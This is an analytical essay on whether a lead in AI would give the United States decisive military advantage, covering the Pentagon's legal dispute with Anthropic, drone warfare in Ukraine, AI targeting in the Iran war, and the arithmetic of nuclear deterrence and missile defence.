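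Weapons take the longest to produce. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) was written by three people from or associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It points out that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A nine-month lead in AI is about 7 percent of that time. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

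AI could shorten some of this. Stephen Ehikian, chief executive of the software company C3 AI, said at the 2025 Reagan forum that shipyards schedule submarine parts with hundreds of spreadsheets, and that a part built out of order can sit rusting on the dock. His company sells software to fix this, but the problem is real. Better scheduling would not increase the supply of steel, trained welders or shipyards.

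Generous and colleagues argue that defence planners had kept weapons programmes roughly in step with science until AI sped up discovery. For example, researchers used to find about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year, and then AI found nearly 400,000 at once. If discoveries useful for armour or missiles start to arrive that fast, the countries that can build new weapons quickly will gain most from them. China's factories would then be at least as much of an advantage as America's laboratories.

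Cyberattacks are the exception, because they need no factory and an agency can use a better model immediately. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has tested how well Anthropic's Mythos can get into highly protected foreign networks. But targets can patch flaws once they discover them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Even if American AI companies are ahead of Chinese ones, the American military may not be able to use everything they make. In July 2025 Anthropic, the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work the next month and read the terms. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he couldn't do, including using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes.

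Three months of negotiation followed. Michael said he asked what would happen if hundreds of drones attacked a sleeping base, or if hypersonic missiles left defenders 90 seconds to react. He said Anthropic offered exceptions but wanted him to call each time he needed one. The company called this account "patently false".

The public argument was mainly about Anthropic's wish to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic said its models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth's January memo required contracts to allow "any lawful use".

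Michael was right that nobody can list every exception in advance for a department of three million people, and no commander wants to ask a supplier's permission during an attack. But the developer probably knows more than the customer about when its model fails. Aircraft engine makers set limits on how their engines are used for the same reason, although they don't usually enforce those limits by contract in wartime.

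According to Michael, the breaking point came after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The operation used software from Palantir, a defence contractor, that ran on Claude. An Anthropic executive then asked Palantir how the military had used the model. Michael took this as a hint that the company might cut off a future operation. Anthropic says his account is false and that it has raised no concerns with partners beyond routine technical discussions.

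On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the new terms, and Amodei refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

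The government didn't apply the ban consistently. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to strip Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, then within a month told them to disregard the order for now. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout. One former senior official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Stanley later used against calls to slow AI development.

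The courts have split because the government relied on two different laws:

| Court | Law | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, Northern District of California | A defence procurement law | Blocked the government in March; set the designation aside on 27 August |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | A 2018 law on supply-chain security | Refused to suspend the designation in April; upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

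The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's evidence as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the government. In April they weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

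In September the majority reasoned that Anthropic could deny the military a function it needed, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the company's motives didn't matter. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, and that the majority's reading would let the government threaten any supplier that openly set limits on its product.

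On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

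The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, and neither court could give it that. The government can punish a company for refusing, but most of its armed forces then have to do without a model that led Raschka's index in early December. In September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers, and that users of Palantir's Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He had a strong incentive to say this, but American companies' models are similar enough in capability that the loss may be small.

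He also said that relying on one company had been a mistake, because the leading company changes every month or even every week. That is a good reason to buy from several companies, but it counts against his claim about dominance, because if the Pentagon can go months without the best model, an enemy can probably manage with a slightly worse one.

### What happened in Ukraine

Neither Ukraine nor Russia makes frontier models, yet they have probably learned more about using AI in battle than anybody else. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres of flight, so both armies added small onboard computers that can lock onto a target and finish the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent.

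At those rates, an army needs about a fifth as many drones per hit, a bigger gain than many new weapons bring. But the gain comes from modest software on a cheap chip, and the other side can capture the drone and copy it. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service examined a Russian drone that chose its own targets and found an American Nvidia processor inside. Ukrainian units gained an advantage by adapting faster than the Russians, and had to keep doing so. An American security executive told The Cipher Brief that the United States was still learning in this area.

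### What happened in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a better test of Michael's claim, because the world's leader in AI was fighting a country with little AI of its own and no nuclear weapons. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

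Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI had mostly worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that such systems produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

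The United States could have struck many of those targets without AI, so the campaign doesn't show how much Maven added. But American forces found and hit targets faster than any army before them, and that wasn't enough to make a much weaker country accept American terms.

A report that planners used an old model for the Iran operations remains unconfirmed but is plausible, since Michael has said that the Pentagon was then relying on a single company, and Hegseth had complained in January about models "months or years old". If the report is true, the United States fought its most AI-dependent campaign so far without a frontier model, which would suggest that having one matters less for targeting than Michael supposes.

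Speed also brought new mistakes. During the war, a flawed AI-based intelligence report almost led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship, according to Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* warns that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They have less time to do that when they receive hundreds a day.

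The weaker side used American AI as well. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. A company can close such an account once it notices, but nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

### Paparo on cheap drones

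Admiral Paparo, the commander in the Pacific, told the Reagan forum that drones have made it harder to invade and hold territory. Armies have traditionally assumed that an attacker needs about three soldiers for every defender. Paparo said that if both sides have drones, the ratio is more like 20 to one, or even 100 to one.

He gave this rough judgment onstage, and he added that drones can also lead an assault. But his judgment is that of the officer who would have had to defend Taiwan, and the war in Ukraine largely supports it. Both armies there have found it very hard to gather troops for an attack without drones spotting them.

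If Paparo is right, AI makes great powers better at stopping each other's attacks, which makes conquest harder. This suits the United States in the Pacific, where it mainly wants to prevent an invasion. But it is bad for any country that hopes to dominate, because a cheap defence helps the weaker side most. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so China would be well supplied to defend itself.

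Paparo saw a different trend in long-range strikes, where drones, electronic warfare and stealth make it easier to hit an important target deep inside a country. An AI leader might therefore be able to do great damage to a rival without being able to occupy it, much as the United States did in Iran.

### Finding and destroying nuclear weapons

China and Russia can both respond to an attack by destroying American cities. Anyone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage has to explain how AI would take that ability away. Patell and Guest write that the country leading in AI would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level, which would require meeting many difficult technical conditions at once.

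The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025. If a surprise US attack destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads on the ground or at sea, 30 would survive. If China launched those and the United States intercepted 90 percent of them in flight, three would reach the United States, each able to destroy the centre of a large city.

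The table shows how much better the attack and the defence would have to be. The last column assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently.

| Destroyed first | Intercepted | Warheads that survive the attack | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 60 | 30 | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 30 | 3 | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | 6 | 0.6 | 47% |
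| 99% | 99% | 6 | 0.06 | 6% |

The number of warheads that could reach America is below 600, because China keeps some in storage and others on shorter-range missiles. Some surviving warheads might also never receive a launch order. But interceptions aren't independent, since a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next. China's arsenal is also growing. If it had 1,000 warheads, five would get through at the example's rates of 95 and 90 percent. At the same rates, eight or nine of Russia's roughly 1,700 deployed warheads would get through.

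Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks light and radar within a short distance, so hunters rely mainly on sound. AI could pick out a faint engine noise in a noisy ocean. Generous and colleagues list finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles as one of the problems on which AI agents could cheaply try thousands of ideas. But AI can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up, so the United States would have to place enough sensors wherever the submarines might go. China has only six missile submarines, and they are noisier than American ones, so it is more exposed at sea than Russia.

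Most of China's warheads are on land, some of them on missiles that trucks carry along roads and into tunnels. AI can search satellite images for these trucks far faster than people can. But a missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move to anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. An attacker would have to follow every truck continuously, through cloud and darkness, and hit them all at about the same time.

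The defender can use AI too. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will help with deception as well as detection. A defending army could use it to design decoy trucks, for example, or to feed a rival's sensors false signals. Even a few resulting mistakes could be enough to protect the defender, because the attacker has to be right about nearly every target.

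### Missile defence and command systems

Michael hopes AI will help intercept missiles. Trump's proposed missile shield, the Golden Dome, would put some of its interceptors in space. Michael told Pirate Wires that the system would have about 90 seconds to see a missile, tell it from a decoy and choose a weapon, which is too little time for people. He is right that this would need automation. AI might well get better at recognising decoys, but the United States would still have to build and launch the interceptors.

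The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If the military fired four at each incoming warhead, it would run out after 11 warheads. China can probably add warheads and decoys for less than the United States would spend on stopping them.

The attacker could instead try to block the launch order. If AI found a way into China's nuclear command network, the surviving missiles might stay in their silos. American officials take this danger to their own forces seriously, and in August 2026 they told AI companies that the government would check whether new models could break into the networks that control nuclear weapons.

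But an attacker couldn't fully test such a weapon without revealing it, and one repair or an unknown backup radio could make it useless. A government that feared losing contact with its forces could also let submarine captains or local commanders launch without its orders. That would make the government harder to disarm and an accidental war more likely.

Generous and colleagues make the most serious case that AI could defeat a deterrent, and the one they worry about is America's. If AI speeds up science enough, an enemy might find weaknesses faster than the United States could fix its submarines and warheads, which take a decade or more to change. They propose preparing many different ways of retaliating, so that no single discovery defeats them all, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. They work in or with the weapons laboratories that would receive much of the money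 for this, but the mismatch in timescales they describe is real.

China could use the same remedy against an American breakthrough. Generous and colleagues also wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. That was a year ago, and a government that made such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

Most specialists still doubt that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accepted that AI could improve each part of a first strike, but argued that an attacker would need near-perfect confidence in all of them together. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in a 2018 RAND study that AI could unsettle deterrence by 2040 even if it didn't work as well as governments feared. A country that thinks its nuclear weapons are vulnerable may build more or be ready to launch them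 more quickly, even if it is wrong.

### Winning battles and dictating terms

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. In a 1995 article on why wars happen, the political scientist James Fearon treated war as a gamble in which even the winner suffers losses. A threat to fight is believable only if the expected gain is greater than the expected losses.

Suppose the United States valued winning a dispute at 1 and avoiding the loss of a city at 50. Even with 99 percent success at both stages, an average of 0.06 warheads would arrive, for an expected loss of 3, which is three times the value of winning. The United States could expect to lose more than it gained by attacking, so China would have reason to doubt the threat. These numbers are invented, but few disputes about trade or territory would justify a 6 percent chance of losing a city. A leader who thought the country's survival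 was at stake would accept more risk.

North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. It has a tiny economy and, by SIPRI's estimate, about 50 warheads. The United States has been far ahead of it in every military technology for decades, yet hasn't been able to make it give up those weapons. China has at least 12 times as many warheads as North Korea.

Nuclear weapons don't deter everything, though. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to destroy or damage several bombers built to carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Countries with nuclear weapons can still lose ships, aircraft and wars to an enemy that doesn't threaten their survival.

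A lead in AI could still matter a great deal. If China tried to invade Taiwan and neither side used nuclear weapons, the result could depend on which side found the other's ships first, kept its networks running and had enough drones and missiles. Better AI could help the United States with all of these, and the prospect of losing might persuade Beijing not to invade. That advantage could save Taiwan, but it wouldn't let Washington dictate terms to a Chinese government that still had its nuclear missiles.
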